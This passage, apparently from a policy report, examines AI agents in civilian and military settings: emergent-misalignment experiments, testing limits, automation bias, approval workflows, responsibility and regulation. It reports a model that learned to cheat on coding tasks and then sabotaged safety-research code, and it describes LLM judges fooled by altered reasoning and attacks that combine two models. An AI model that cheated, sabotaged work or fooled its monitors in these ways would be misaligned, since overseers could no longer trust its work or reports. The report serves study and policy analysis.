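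In a comparison set of examples, the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The model learned to write the same flawed code but showed almost none of the wider change, so the code alone was not responsible. The most likely explanation is that the first set of examples strengthened a general pattern of deceiving or harming users, while the second fitted the pattern of an honest assistant helping a teacher.

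Other teams have found the same effect with different training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning models as small as half a billion parameters on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Researchers at OpenAI largely reversed it by fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples.

Most of these experiments measured what models wrote, not what they did with tools. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, comes closer to studying agents. They trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. After learning to cheat, the model also tried to sabotage code written for safety research in some trials. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated, but most of the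 wider misconduct disappeared.

No published experiment appears to apply the same test to military retraining. Companies such as Scout AI retrain commercial models for armed forces but have not published their data or before-and-after tests of the models' general conduct. Judging from the experiments, training on examples of lawful attacks under explicit orders could have little wider effect, since these may resemble the security class more than the secret sabotage. But a developer who removes refusals by rewarding compliance with every violent request might train in a much broader habit than intended. The closest military evidence is the DroneCATS result, in which a model fine-tuned as a pilot became a worse commander but showed no sign of hostile behaviour.

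### One mistaken identity in three agents

The same mistake can have very different consequences depending on what the agent controls. In each invented case below, an agent receives a description, compares it with the candidates it can find, and acts on the best match, which is wrong.

| | Calendar assistant | Payment agent | Armed drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Invite Anna Keller to Friday's meeting | Pay Anna Keller's invoice for €4,500 | Destroy the military truck on the valley road |
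| Mistake | Picks another Anna Keller from the address book | Picks another Anna Keller from the saved payees | Picks a civilian truck with a similar outline |
| Time to notice | Until Friday | Seconds, if the transfer is instant | Seconds before impact |
| Way back | The user cancels the invitation | The bank asks for the money back, and may not get it | None |
| Who suffers | The user, slightly | The user, and the supplier who goes unpaid | The people in or near the truck |

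A better model would reduce the number of wrong matches in all three cases, but the agents also need different standards for acting on a match. Let *q* be the probability that the match is right, *B* the benefit of acting on a right one and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one. Acting without asking is worthwhile only if *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, which means:

*q* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

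Suppose that sparing the user a question is worth €1. If the embarrassment of a wrong invitation is equivalent to losing €2, the calendar assistant should act when it is more than 67% sure. If the bank recovers half of all misdirected payments, a wrong transfer costs €2,250 on average, and the payment agent needs to be more than 99.95% sure. Few agents could justify such confidence from a name alone, so the payment agent should ask, "Which Anna Keller?"

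The law of war does not let an attacker offset a civilian's life against a moment of an operator's time, so that kind of calculation cannot settle what the drone should do. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. The drone may also be unable to ask an operator if it has lost its radio link.

Speed makes the error harder to correct. Liu and colleagues note that a robot's safety checks must run within strict time limits, and that a small error at one step can change what the robot observes at the next. Once the drone turns towards the wrong truck, the right one may leave the camera's view, so the mistake is no longer visible in later images. The payment agent's record, by contrast, still contains both Anna Kellers after the transfer.

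The mistakes also differ in who they harm and what those people can do about it. The calendar's owner chose the assistant, sees the wrong name and can switch to another product. The unpaid supplier did not choose the payment agent but can send a reminder. The people in the truck did not choose the drone either, and survivors may be unable to find out whether a person or a program targeted them.

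## Testing, human approval and responsibility

An organisation that uses an agent can deal with a mistake like the one about the truck by testing the agent before using it, giving a person control while it runs, and holding someone responsible afterwards. These safeguards depend on one another. Supervisors who don't know how often an agent fails can't tell when to doubt it, and a court can't judge supervisors fairly without knowing what they could have seen and done.

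### How a test result supports a claim

Suppose an army wants to know whether a planning agent makes a dangerous recommendation in fewer than 1% of tasks. Testers give it 300 tasks and find no dangerous recommendations. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The testers can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

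That calculation holds only if the trials were independent, the tasks resembled real ones, and the agent in service is the same one that was tested. Richard and colleagues divide this reasoning into a claim (the failure rate is below 1%), evidence (the 300 results) and an argument that connects them. They conclude that agents mainly weaken the argument. Testers can follow every required procedure and still learn little about how the agent will behave in service.

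One study screened 26 documents, mostly from US, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. It then identified eight assumptions, in four groups, that these methods make about the system being tested.

| Group | What established methods assume | Why agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The system can be specified | Testers can sort its possible behaviour into classes and try a sample from each | Two actions of the same type can differ greatly, such as moving a repair unit and moving the unit that protects the main attack |
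| | Testers know its inputs in advance | The agent chooses its own sources, and may treat text it finds there as an instruction |
| | Its tools and connections stay the same | Operators can add tools and subagents after the test |
| It stays stable | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small early differences can grow |
| | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory changes while its software stays the same |
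| | Its objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, and a sensible response to new intelligence can look the same as a misread order |
| It can be assembled from tested parts | Parts behave much as they did when tested alone | One agent's output becomes another's input, in wording nobody specified |
| It can be supervised | A person understands it and has the awareness, authority and time to intervene | It is opaque, it changes, and it may act faster than a person can follow |

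The evidence for the right-hand column is mostly indirect. Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from descriptions of agents and testing methods and ran no tests of their own, and classified programmes may already have solved some of them. An experiment they cite supports the point about assembly. An attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time by attacking either model alone.

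### How memory makes a test out of date

One of their scenarios involves an agent that maintains a shared picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. It keeps its memory when one officer hands over to the next, so the new officer inherits an up-to-date picture. The following sequence is an invented example of what could go wrong:

1. In March, testers run the agent with an empty memory. It flags 98 of 100 suspicious boats, and the navy approves it.
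2. In April, several fast boats leave a fishing port and turn out to be harmless. The agent stores a note that fast boats from this port are fishing boats.
3. In May, another fast boat leaves the port at night. The model receives the radar data together with the note, and gives the boat a low priority.
4. The officer on duty sees no alarm. Nothing on the screen shows that the low priority comes from the agent's own inference in April.

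Nobody changed the model, the scaffold or the tools between March and May. But the agent's action *a* depends on its memory *m* as well as its current input *x*:

*a* = *f*(*x*, *m*)

The navy tested *f* in March with an empty memory, *m*. By May, when the officer relies on *f*, *m* contains two months of notes. Version control records changes to *f* but not to *m*. Since repeat tests usually follow a declared change, nothing prompts the navy to test again, even though the 98% figure may no longer be accurate.

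The navy could freeze the agent's memory, but it would lose the continuity it bought the agent for. Richard and colleagues discuss several alternatives. The navy could keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, give it a sample of live inputs and compare its answers with those of the agent in service. Testers could also remove or alter a memory and rerun the same case, which would show whether the note about the port changed the boat's priority. Testers can find a difference with either method, but a person still has to judge whether the agent has learned something useful or gone wrong. Tracing the note to its origin is harder, because the software has to record each note's source when it writes the note, and few deployed systems seem to do this.

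Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, also argue that tests before deployment cover only some of the situations an agent will meet. They expect that even an agent that got a perfect score in testing would become unreliable in unfamiliar situations. They propose software that flags unfamiliar inputs and shows the operator some of the agent's internal workings, so that the operator can decide whether to intervene. They have not tested the proposal, and flagging unfamiliar inputs might not help the naval officer, because a fast boat is a familiar input and only the memory has changed.

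### Narrower claims that testing can support

Richard and colleagues don't think that testing agents is futile. They find that published methods cannot support a broad claim, such as that an agent is safe for military command, but that narrower claims are within reach if the methods mature:

- **A bounded mission:** the agent is fit for one role under stated conditions, such as proposing supply routes in a particular region. Makers of self-driving cars already specify the roads, speeds and weather for which they designed a car. A battlefield is harder to specify because an enemy tries to change the conditions.
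- **A correct path:** testers check the agent's steps as well as its final answer, since a good plan may conceal an unauthorised action on the way.
- **Rules enforced by software:** ordinary code checks each high-consequence action against an explicit rule and blocks violations, as the flight assistant's scaffold did with the €45 payment.
- **Known variation:** testers run the same task many times from the same starting memory and report how much the results differ, so that they can later distinguish a real change from ordinary variation.

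Checking every step an agent takes is a lot of work, so testers often use another language model as a judge. These judges can be misled. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised false-positive rates by up to 90%. They recommend using these judges to sort cases for people to examine, rather than to certify a system.

Some evidence about an agent can only come from using it, because nobody can know in advance what it will later remember. Richard and colleagues therefore treat permission to use an agent as a decision that someone has to keep renewing. Evidence would expire under defined conditions, such as a set date, the addition of a new tool or a measured change in behaviour, and a named body would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They concede that nobody has established how large a change should trigger a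 new test.

They identify the assumption about supervision but don't assess how to test it, because testing it requires experiments on people. Many public commitments to human oversight rely on this assumption.

### What counts as meaningful human control

An agent with a human in the loop waits until a person approves its action, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead unless the person intervenes. Neither term indicates whether the person understands the decision or could realistically change it.

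The British campaign group Article 36 brought the term "meaningful human control" into debates about autonomous weapons in 2013, but governments have not agreed on a definition. The US directive on such weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control of an autonomous system. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, for example by breaking off an attack when civilians appear. People must also be able to trace its actions back to at least one person who understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

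According to Richard and colleagues, supervision requires an accurate understanding of the system, awareness of the situation, authority to intervene, and enough time. These conditions are easier to check in a headquarters. An officer who has to approve every strike but sees only a name and a score is in the loop but lacks meaningful control. A captain who switches on a ship's close-in gun in the open sea may have meaningful control without approving any shots, because almost nothing except an incoming missile would make it fire.

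### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The naval officer in May could easily make an error of omission.

The most direct military evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In the study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of each aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, attributed to an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries.

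In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%, but these figures include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model. These estimates are a better guide to what an officer might do with a bad recommendation.

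By the researchers' count, both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the count seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. The totals match the number of all easier trials with AI advice. Still, rejecting good advice can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues say the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification from the ship's combat system before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

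The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials against 4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' response is sensible if the testing is good, but it also means an out-of-date test can mislead the supervisor as well as the buyer.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped the cadets, but their experiment cannot establish this. The cadets were volunteers from a single course, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They were students classifying pictures with no lives at stake, and the experiment could not detect errors of omission.

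A study of radiologists, which *Augmentation or erosion?* attributes to Dratsch and colleagues, found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A real product might make fewer mistakes, so these figures don't transfer directly, but fewer mistakes could also lead people to check less.

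One reason for the difference may be that a mammogram is harder to check than the shape of a wing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The effect was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, whereas several of the studies that found it relied on paid online participants with little reason to check carefully. The radiologists don't fit this pattern, since they were experts doing a familiar task. A hospital trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians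 whose patients had used the chatbot and those whose patients had not. This is some evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but the trial did not deliberately give them wrong advice.

On this evidence, human approval catches some errors, but the share it catches varies so much between tasks that an army would have to measure it for each task.

### Eighty-six seconds per decision

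Reviewers also need time. Suppose a system produces 1,000 recommendations in a day, about the number of targets US forces reported striking on the first day of the war with Iran. If *r* reviewers are on duty at all times and each recommendation needs one reviewer, the time available per recommendation is 86,400 × *r* / 1,000 seconds. The last column assumes that half the recommendations arrive within two hours.

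| Reviewers on duty | Time per decision, evenly spread | Time per decision in the busy two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 21 | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |

Fourteen minutes might be enough to compare a target with a second, independent image, but probably not to get an answer from a unit on the ground. If a proper check takes half an hour, the headquarters needs 21 people on duty at all times, which means 63 people working in three eight-hour shifts. It needs twice as many if two people must check each target separately, and still more for busy periods.

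Richard and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that keeps reassigning military units. The number of items to review depends on how many the system produces, not on how many officers there are, and officers have the least time to intervene when events move fastest. They also warn that approval rates rise both when a system improves and when approval becomes routine. An army whose officers approve 99% of recommendations can't tell from that number which has happened. They recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. A headquarters could learn more by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many its officers reject.

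### A programmer who clicks "approve"

Anthropic ran that kind of test on people who supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command.

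The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier that checks each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers refused only six that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default for many customers, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own code, and people with something to lose might have been more careful. But that doesn't easily explain why the testers got worse during the session, since they had just as little to lose at the start.

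Among sessions that its safety system had already flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because it covers only flagged sessions and because users had chosen which mode to work in.

The officer and the programmer both have to make approval decisions repeatedly, but programmers can usually take as long as they like over a request, so lack of time doesn't fully explain their habit of approving. Giving an officer 14 minutes instead of 86 seconds makes a real check possible, but doesn't ensure that the officer still makes one at the fiftieth target.

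### Reserving approval for grave or irreversible acts

The natural response is to ask people for approval less often, and only for actions that are serious or hard to undo. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Users probably reject some plans over taste rather than danger, but the rejections show that people don't approve everything automatically.

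Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, for example, checks each item himself when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf, but lets it run without approvals when it writes his own code.

This approach also gives reviewers more time for each decision. If only 20 of an agent's 1,000 daily actions are grave, one reviewer on an eight-hour shift has 24 minutes for each.

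Something still has to pick out those 20. A fixed rule works well for categories that are easy to define, such as payments above €100 or backup deletions, but less well when several harmless-looking steps add up to a dangerous one. A classifier can take context into account, but no person sees the cases it misses, and in Anthropic's experiment it missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

Reserving human approval for grave and irreversible acts also does little for targeting, because every strike is such an act and all 1,000 targets on the list would still need approval. The headquarters can add reviewers or strike fewer targets. It could also let officers approve a category of target instead of each one, but if the software then selects and attacks the individual objects, the system is an autonomous weapon. In military work, reserving approval for grave acts therefore mainly suits jobs such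 as ordering parts or revising schedules.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

If testing and supervision both fail and someone dies, people will ask who is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that for some machines the answer may be nobody, and called this a responsibility gap. In a 2007 article titled *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. Together, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

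1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
2. A machine that learns from experience may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee or control.
3. Holding either of them responsible for those acts would therefore be unfair.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either. Sparrow's reason is that it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.
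5. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm such machines do.
6. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
7. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Matthias's argument ends at step 5. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap. Sparrow added the last two steps. He compared blaming the programmer to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home, and thought it unfair to blame a commander for targets the machine had chosen.

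Premise 1 is too strong if it means that people must foresee the particular act. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon mistakes a civilian truck for a military one in about one strike in 100, and more often on a busy road. A commander who launches it there anyway takes a known risk with other people's lives. That is a familiar ground for blame, even though the commander cannot predict which strike will go wrong.

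Premise 2 does not apply to every autonomous weapon. Harpy, for example, compares signals with a library that people compiled. An agent that keeps a memory fits the premise better, since its maker cannot know what it will have stored after two months, but people can still foresee that the memory will change. If the navy keeps using its agent after the test evidence has expired, the people who decided to do so are at fault for not finding out how its memory had changed.

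### Commanders, developers and states

Replies to Matthias and Sparrow usually hold that one or more of three parties remain answerable.

| Party | Why it is answerable | Where this can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Chose the weapon, the area and the time, and has a duty to supervise subordinates | War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake based on a misleading test report may not be a crime |
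| Developer | May have been negligent in design, testing or warnings | Several companies may have supplied the model, the scaffold and the weapon, and secrecy can hide the fault |
| State | Its armed forces' conduct counts as its own, so nobody has to prove an individual's guilt | Victims may have no court that can make it pay |

The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does. That would give victims someone to hold to account, but a person who agrees to take the blame has not necessarily done anything wrong.

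These replies show that someone can often be made to pay, explain or resign. They leave a smaller gap, in which a weapon kills people unlawfully but no individual is guilty of a crime. The same can happen with an ordinary missile if its guidance fails without warning. Sparrow could answer that an autonomous weapon is different because its victims died by a choice that no person made, and that compensation from a state does not change this. His argument will seem stronger to readers who think a person must decide on every deliberate killing than to readers who mainly want victims to have a remedy.

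Investigators may also blame someone who had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If a reviewer with 86 seconds per target approves a wrong one, the reviewer's name is on the record. The people who assigned 1,000 targets to one reviewer had much more influence over the outcome, but their names may not be there. Blaming the reviewer is fairer if the conditions for meaningful control were met.

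In any of these cases, investigators need records. Richard and colleagues describe logs that show which memories, tools and sources an agent used, and recordings that let testers replay a run with the same inputs. They caution that a log can show the agent read the note about the fishing port, but not that the note caused the low priority.

### What the law of agency offers for civilian assistants

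Courts have long experience with agents in the legal sense, people who act on behalf of a principal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider the rules on scope of authority, loyalty, disclosure and delegation particularly relevant to AI agents, but do not work out how they would apply. For the assistant that rebooked the flight to Lisbon, they might work as follows:

- **Scope of authority:** the user allows the assistant to spend up to €50, but it buys a €900 ticket with the saved card. In common law, principals are bound by acts they authorised, and also by acts that their own conduct led an outsider to believe they had authorised. The airline saw only a valid login and card, so by analogy the user might have to pay it and then seek the money from someone else.
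- **Loyalty:** a human agent must put the principal's interests first. An assistant that prefers airlines that pay its maker a commission would violate this rule.
- **Disclosure:** a human agent must pass on facts that matter to the principal. The assistant should tell the user that a cheaper ticket involves a night in an airport.
- **Delegation:** a human agent generally needs the principal's permission to hand the work to someone else. An assistant that uses subagents should have similar permission, and Richard and colleagues suggest recording who gave authority to whom at each handover.

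These rules are useful because they deal with the gap between access and authority that led to the deletion of PocketOS's database.

The analogy between human agents and software agents fails when something goes wrong. A travel agent who buys a €900 ticket without permission can owe the client or the airline compensation, and may lose a job or a licence. Software has no money and no legal personality, so nobody can sue it or make it careful by threatening to. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law says that a computer program cannot legally be an agent and treats it as an instrument of its user.

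Someone else therefore has to bear the duties that a human agent would have. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, not on the law of agency, and the decision does not bind other courts.

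That case was simple because the airline ran the chatbot on its own website. With a personal assistant, the user gives the instructions, and the scaffold and the model may come from different companies. If the user set a clear limit of €50 and the scaffold failed to enforce it, the scaffold's supplier is most obviously responsible for the loss. If the user handed over a password and asked for "the best flight", the user has a weaker claim. The terms of service may also limit what the supplier has to pay, which could leave the user with most of the €900 bill.

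## Whether one set of rules can cover the whole range

A court can decide after the event whether an airline must pay for its chatbot's mistake, but lawmakers who want to prevent harm have to decide in advance which systems a rule covers. They can base that decision on what a system can do, what people use it for, or who uses it.

### One model in four jobs

Suppose a company trains a large general-purpose model and sells it as an office assistant. Most customers use it for email and spreadsheets, but one uses it to rank job applicants. An army runs a copy on its own network to plan fuel deliveries. Later, a contractor connects the army's copy to a drone's flight controller and lets it attack any vehicle that matches a description. The model's parameters stay the same throughout.

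The table shows how three simple rules apply to these jobs. Under the capability rule, developers must test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The use rule requires human oversight of systems that rank applicants or select targets. Under the user rule, armed forces need a senior official's permission for every AI system they use.

| Job | Capability rule | Use rule | User rule |
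|---|---|---|---|
| Email and spreadsheets | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Ranking applicants | Applies, but the tests may ignore hiring | Applies | Does not apply |
| Planning fuel deliveries | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |
| Attacking vehicles | Applies, but requires nothing new when the contractor connects the drone | Applies | Applies, exactly as it does to fuel deliveries |

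A capability rule for models takes effect while the developer can still change the model. But it burdens a harmless office product and misses small models such as the fine-tuned drone pilot in DroneCATS. It also misses Harpy, which needs no such model. A capability rule can instead apply to the finished system, as the UN experts' characterisation of autonomous weapons does. It would then cover the drone but not the office assistant, though it would take effect only after someone had assembled the drone.

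A rule based on use fits the harm most closely, but someone has to find out how the model is being used. Its developer may never learn that a contractor has connected it to a drone on a classified network. Anthropic had the same problem with its contractual limits because it could not see what the Department of War did with Claude.

A regulator can apply a rule based on who uses an agent without knowing much about the software, and can inspect an army's training and records as well as its machines. However, such a rule misses an armed group that downloads a model, and it applies the same procedure to an army's fuel deliveries and its air strikes.

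### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bases its rules on both capability and use. It does not name AI agents as a class, but an agent built around a language model easily fits its definition of an AI system, which covers software that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

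Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training material and give information to companies that build on them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can add other models to this group based on criteria that include a model's autonomy and the tools it can access, which is about as close as the Act comes to naming agents.

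Other duties depend on the system's purpose. The Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and parts of law enforcement. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight, and the Act mentions the danger of automation bias. A business that uses a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants can legally become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. This rule covers the second job in the table, where the original seller may not know what its customer is doing.

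The flight assistant is not on the Act's high-risk list. Its maker must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and may not use certain techniques, such as seriously harmful manipulation. But the Act does not set a spending limit or require the user's consent to each payment. A passenger with an unwanted €900 ticket would have to rely on contract law, consumer law and the rules on payments.

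Companies do not yet have to meet the high-risk duties. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. The duties on general-purpose models already apply, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break them.

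### What the military exclusion covers

The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used, with or without modification, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the purpose and applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so a private contractor working on a weapon can benefit from it as much as an army can.

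"Exclusively" might seem to bring any model with civilian customers back under the Act. But the introductory recitals, which guide courts in interpreting the text, take each use separately:

- If an army uses a commercial office assistant to find targets, that use is outside the Act, although the same product remains covered in civilian offices.
- If a company sells one system for both military and civilian purposes, it must comply with the Act, but the army may still use the system for defence without following it.
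- If police borrow a military drone system to watch a crowd, the Act applies to that use, and the police must make sure that the system complies.

The exclusion refers to AI systems but does not mention general-purpose models. A company that sells its model in the EU for ordinary purposes therefore appears to keep its duties as a model provider even if an army also uses the model. Those duties might produce useful information about the model's weaknesses, but they would not require anyone to test the armed drone.

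### Voluntary measures in Singapore and the United States

The Singapore framework that Raji and Bashir quote on the lack of an agreed definition explicitly covers agents. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published it in January 2026 for organisations that deploy them. It advises these organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, choose points at which a person must approve an action, and test the agent before introducing it gradually. It also asks them to train users and check whether human oversight still works, since reviewers may come to trust the agent too much.

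Much of this advice matches the evidence on approvals and memory. But the framework is voluntary, so ignoring it is not itself illegal. Companies are still answerable under Singapore's ordinary law for harm their agents cause, and a court might treat the framework as evidence of what a careful business would have done.

NIST, the US agency whose workshops produced the three axes for unmanned vehicles, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative covers how agents from different companies communicate, how an agent proves its identity and authority, and how developers can protect agents against attacks such as prompt injection. NIST had already asked the public for information on agent security and for comments on a paper about agent identity.

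An identity standard could help a bank check that an assistant has the customer's permission to pay, but it would not determine who bears the loss if the assistant misuses that permission. NIST's standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

| Measure | How it covers agents | Legal force | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Through rules on models and uses | Binding, with fines | Partly in effect; high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
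| Singapore's framework | By name | Voluntary guidance | Published in January 2026 |
| NIST's initiative | By name | Voluntary standards | Under way; NIST does not appear to have issued a final standard for agents |

The two measures that name agents are therefore the ones that companies are free to ignore.

### The UN conference of November 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It has separate protocols for weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

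Governments' expert group agreed in September on elements of a possible instrument, so governments had a text going into the convention's November review conference. The group had not settled whether the instrument should be binding, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. By then, Human Rights Watch reported, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention.

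In October, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, an AFP report, lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, says in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* that China supports a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", which commits it to very little.

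The committee's 2025 resolution had received 156 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly then adopted it by 164 votes to 6, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). That resolution was milder, asking the experts to finish their text with a view to future negotiations. Support seems to have held as the request became firmer, but such resolutions do not oblige anyone to negotiate or change their weapons.

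Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Campaigners and the Red Cross wanted them finished within a year, while the United States had suggested five years of work on a non-binding text.

Delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Infocom reports that they had spent hours that night on a few words, and that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had earlier led to some formal sessions being cancelled. The parties agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press story *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thoeni, said some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate", Yeni Şafak reports in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer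 robots' pact*.

Anews reports that, under the new mandate, a group of governmental experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Even a protocol would bind only the states that ratified it.

*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that around 100 states support binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them. Decisions made by consensus leave no voting record, so outsiders rely on diplomats and journalists for these positions. The October vote supports the reports, because all three countries voted against the resolution. It is harder to establish how much each country did to weaken the final text. In AP's report, the claim that Russia and the United States blocked stronger language comes from activists.

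Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a watered-down mandate. Both descriptions are fair. The parties now have a deadline and the task of writing an instrument, but the states that opposed binding rules in November can oppose them again in 2028.

Supporters could instead take the issue to the General Assembly, where a majority decides, or negotiate outside the UN. A group of states took the second route with anti-personnel mines in 1997, after talks under the convention had produced only limited restrictions. They got a strict treaty quickly, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

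### The case for a treaty

The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately foresee or control, as well as those designed or used to target people directly. It wants states to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, makes similar demands.

The ban on unpredictable weapons builds on attackers' existing duty to limit the effects of an attack, which they cannot do if they do not know what those effects will be. Even if this duty already makes using such a weapon illegal, at present each army decides for itself, often in secret, whether its weapon is predictable enough. A treaty could set the same limits for every army, such as a maximum search time or a ban on use in towns. Other governments and journalists would find it easier to notice a breach of such a limit than to judge an army's private opinion of its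 own software.

The ban on targeting people is based on how hard it is to recognise who may be attacked. An army's tank is normally a lawful target whoever is inside it. A soldier stops being a lawful target on surrendering or when too badly wounded to fight, and the only sign of this may be a gesture that a camera misses. Carrying a rifle doesn't reliably identify a fighter either, because a farmer may carry one too.

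However, most of the people these weapons endanger may be inside vehicles or buildings. A munition that targets trucks can mistake a bus for one and kill the passengers. Because the munition does not target people directly, the proposed ban would not cover it, and civilians on the road would depend on restrictions on where and for how long armies may use it. Those restrictions may matter more than either ban, though they attract less attention.

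Nakamitsu also finds it morally repugnant that a machine could decide to take a human life, an objection that would apply even to a machine that never mistook a civilian for a soldier. An opponent can answer that people in a war zone may care more about surviving than about who made the decision. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, banning them on principle would lead to more civilian deaths.

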